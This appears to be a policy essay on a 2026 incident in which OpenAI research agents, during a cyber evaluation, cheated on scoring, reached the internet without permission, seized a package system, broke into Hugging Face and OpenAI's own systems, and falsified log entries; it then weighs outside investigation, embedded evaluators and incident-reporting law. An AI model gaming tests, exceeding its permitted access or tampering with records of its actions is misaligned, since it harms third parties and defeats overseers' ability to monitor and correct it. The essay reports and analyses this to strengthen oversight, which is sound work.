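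The agents' recorded reasoning suggests that most were trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test. Within four hours they had a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). But they expected the scoring program to read their records and disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack was unnecessary even for cheating.

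The agents got in by using login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and by exploiting weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. They gained administrator-level access to some of its infrastructure and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI's report gives the following sequence of events:

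| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym but let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the package system, and shut it down |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes the package system |
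| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to discover agents attacking its own systems |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the connection |
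| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face therefore noticed the break-in first. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* summarises OpenAI's initial public account, in which OpenAI's security team discovered the models' unusual activity, Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems, and the two teams then got in touch. This account omits that OpenAI's alert came six days after the break-in ended and concerned a different attack. OpenAI made the connection to the break-in after its staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins because of the attack.

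OpenAI had also missed several warnings. In early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board, although another team had seen one in May. The warning failed to get from one part of the company to another, much as a warning failed to get from one airline to another before the crash of TWA Flight 514. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

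### What the other models could contribute

Bug bounties and flaw reports could not have prevented the break-in, because outside researchers had no access to the research model or the test. They did find traces the agents had left on the public internet. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers believe that OpenAI knew about this by June. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had apparently chosen not to disclose it. But outsiders can find such traces only after agents have escaped, and can't see what instructions the agents had or why they behaved as they did.

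Coordinated vulnerability disclosure was still useful for the software the agents had exploited. OpenAI told JFrog about the weaknesses and helped test the patches, and one of the weaknesses received a CVE identifier. Other companies needed the patches too because they use the same package system. Hugging Face had to learn how the agents had got in and which login details to replace.

Patching the package system did not correct the models' behaviour, though. After OpenAI blocked the weakness it had found on 5 July, agents found another within a few days. On 19 July they took over one of OpenAI's machines using a Linux vulnerability that was already public. BeyondTrust customers faced the same problem when attackers reached them within days of an announcement, but OpenAI's attackers were already inside its systems.

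Drug-style surveillance would have had little data, because only a few OpenAI staff used the research model. There was no population of users to report harm or to serve as the denominator for a rate. Pooling reports of smaller events inside AI companies might have helped. Blumenthal quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that, internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while". The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of cases of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks. If companies had compared such cases, they might have seen earlier that giving agents impossible tasks was dangerous. But Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

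The nuclear approach fits these early warnings better. A reactor's operator must report a prohibited condition even if nobody is hurt, and an agent's escape from its sandbox is clearly such a condition. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to report the unauthorised internet access in May and the takeover of its package system, which staff discovered on 5 July. A good report would also have listed similar earlier events, so its writer might have learned about the message board in May.

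A report alone would not have stopped the attack. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after shutting down the package system. Within those two days, a regulator would have needed to read and understand the report, and have the power to require an explanation before testing resumed. The 60-day deadline for a nuclear plant's written reports would have been far too long.

Current American law doesn't clearly require such a report. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) identifies a gap in how the law covers serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent risk of catastrophe. The break-in didn't kill or injure anyone. California's SB 53 covers some deception by models, but lawyers could dispute whether these agents deceived OpenAI in the way the law requires, and whether they materially increased a catastrophic risk.

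### An investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate, and METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. No outsider could have obtained this material by testing a public chatbot or collecting complaints.

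OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, and almost all the evidence came from 7 to 13 July. The investigators had seven agreed questions to answer. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its plans to prevent a repeat, and they did not examine the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They also could not run the main research model, which OpenAI said it had made off limits to its own researchers too.

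The most important omission was how training had produced the behaviour. On 28 July, the day before the first visit, METR had published a framework for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to ask what motives lay behind an agent's misbehaviour and how training had produced them. OpenAI discusses this in its own report and says, for example, that it had trained the research model to be highly persistent. But METR did not see that report before publication and was not allowed to check its claims as part of the investigation. An air crash investigation with the same limits could describe the flight's final minutes but not examine how the manufacturer had designed the aircraft.

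More access improved the investigation. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and shared a much larger set. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that a later agent with the same name had organised much of the cheating.

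OpenAI deserves credit for sharing more than it had promised, but the investigators depended on its cooperation. METR says that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its main conclusions. This unusually frank admission is a good argument for having investigators who don't need an invitation.

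Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to rely on AI to read them, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made mistakes and tended to describe the agents' behaviour too charitably, and METR can't rule out that it was deliberately misleading. In future, investigators should also use models from other developers, which would at least make a shared bias less likely.

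Agents had also tampered with the evidence. At least 7% of the records contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. METR found only small, obvious experiments of this kind and no sign of successful large-scale tampering. Still, flight recorders don't have to withstand tampering by the aircraft they record. In October, METR argued that companies should protect their tools for observing AI systems as critical security infrastructure.

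### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside team that arrives after an incident may have only days to understand months of activity. AI companies have therefore begun letting independent evaluators work inside them before anything goes wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies deceptive AI, wants to do this work itself, but its point about timing is correct.

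Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR staff had started to receive "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees have this access, along with company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

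A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with an agreed subject: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or OpenAI's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. The evaluators can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo also has the right to disclose the limits it worked under, so readers should be able to tell what it could not examine.

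The closest equivalent in nuclear power is the resident inspector. The table compares the new arrangements with these inspectors and with air accident investigators:

| | Who decides that they may enter | What they can see | Who decides what to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Much of what an employee can | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Four evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI | Material within an agreed subject | OpenAI can redact, and can request delays |
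| NRC resident inspectors | The government | What regular plant employees can | The NRC, under public rules |
| NTSB investigators | The government | Evidence from an accident, which they can demand by subpoena | The NTSB, under public rules |

Government investigators also withhold some evidence. WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* explains that the law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit recordings. But after a crash, an airline can't keep other evidence secret just because it would be embarrassing or useful to a competitor.

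*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, shows how much a company's power to redact matters. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster, which may well be a good reason, particularly for people worried about the pace of AI. METR could also disclose that there were redactions and describe those that mattered to its conclusions. But outsiders can't check the reasoning, so they have to trust METR.

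Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks they should not. He argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its building also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors represent a regulator.

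The charge about authority is correct, but the one about independence is harder to assess. METR staff have spent weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents, and METR has said publicly that they found new weaknesses in both, so it is willing to report some unwelcome findings. We can't infer from this what it would do if a finding could end its access.

Some people who welcome OpenAI's programme also criticise it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that Altman had promised "employee level" access, and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the programme does not meet that promise. Unlike these critics, a regulator could refuse to accept a weaker version.

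Access alone is not enough. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. This resembles Ortega's plan for incident reports, in which anything that contradicts a developer's safety case counts as an incident. If OpenAI had claimed, for example, that no agent under test could reach the internet without permission, an evaluator who learned of the events of May would have known at once that the claim was false.

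### Lawsuits and the case for compulsory investigation

On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators, California sued the company over the break-in. The suit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

A suit like this could discourage candour. OpenAI published a list of the warnings its staff had missed, and admitted that it might have responded sooner. A plaintiff could use these facts to argue that the attack was foreseeable. Another company's lawyers might now advise it to publish less, or to keep evaluators away from anything that looks like an incident.

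This is a real drawback, but it is easy to exaggerate. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew of its own involvement, and had told law enforcement, so OpenAI could not have kept the event secret for long. The threat of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to secure their tests. The suit came almost three months after OpenAI's report, so it can't have affected the report. If the suit does discourage disclosure, the effect would appear in how companies handle the next incident.

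Aviation deals with the conflict by separating investigation from blame. American law bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but people can still sue and get the underlying facts in other ways. AI investigations could have the same protection, but companies should not get complete immunity, which aviation doesn't grant after accidents either.

Even with protection, companies could still refuse an investigation. Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams, argue that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to establish what happened in the Hugging Face case. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR. Fortune (2026) has also called for a regulator that can make companies hand over evidence, and Blumenthal's proposed Artificial Intelligence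 Risk Evaluation Act would require independent audits.

Congress can ask questions in the meantime. Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had withheld anything from METR and Redwood, and why it had limited the dates. *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, by midian182, reports that Senator Josh Hawley began a subcommittee investigation and sent 16 questions of his own. But senators' staff are unlikely to read 1,300 technical records, and politicians of either party may be more interested in embarrassing a company than in helping its competitors avoid the same mistake.

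The case for a permanent investigative body is therefore strong, at least for frontier developers. There are few of them, they keep detailed records, and one failure can harm people who never chose to use their products. The body would need enough staff and computing power to analyse those records, and the right to order a company to preserve them as soon as the company reports an incident. It would not have to investigate every agent that cheats on a test. METR proposed in July that companies log all such incidents and that independent researchers investigate the most serious. If the body could inspect those logs, it could choose the cases itself, including near misses like those of May and June.
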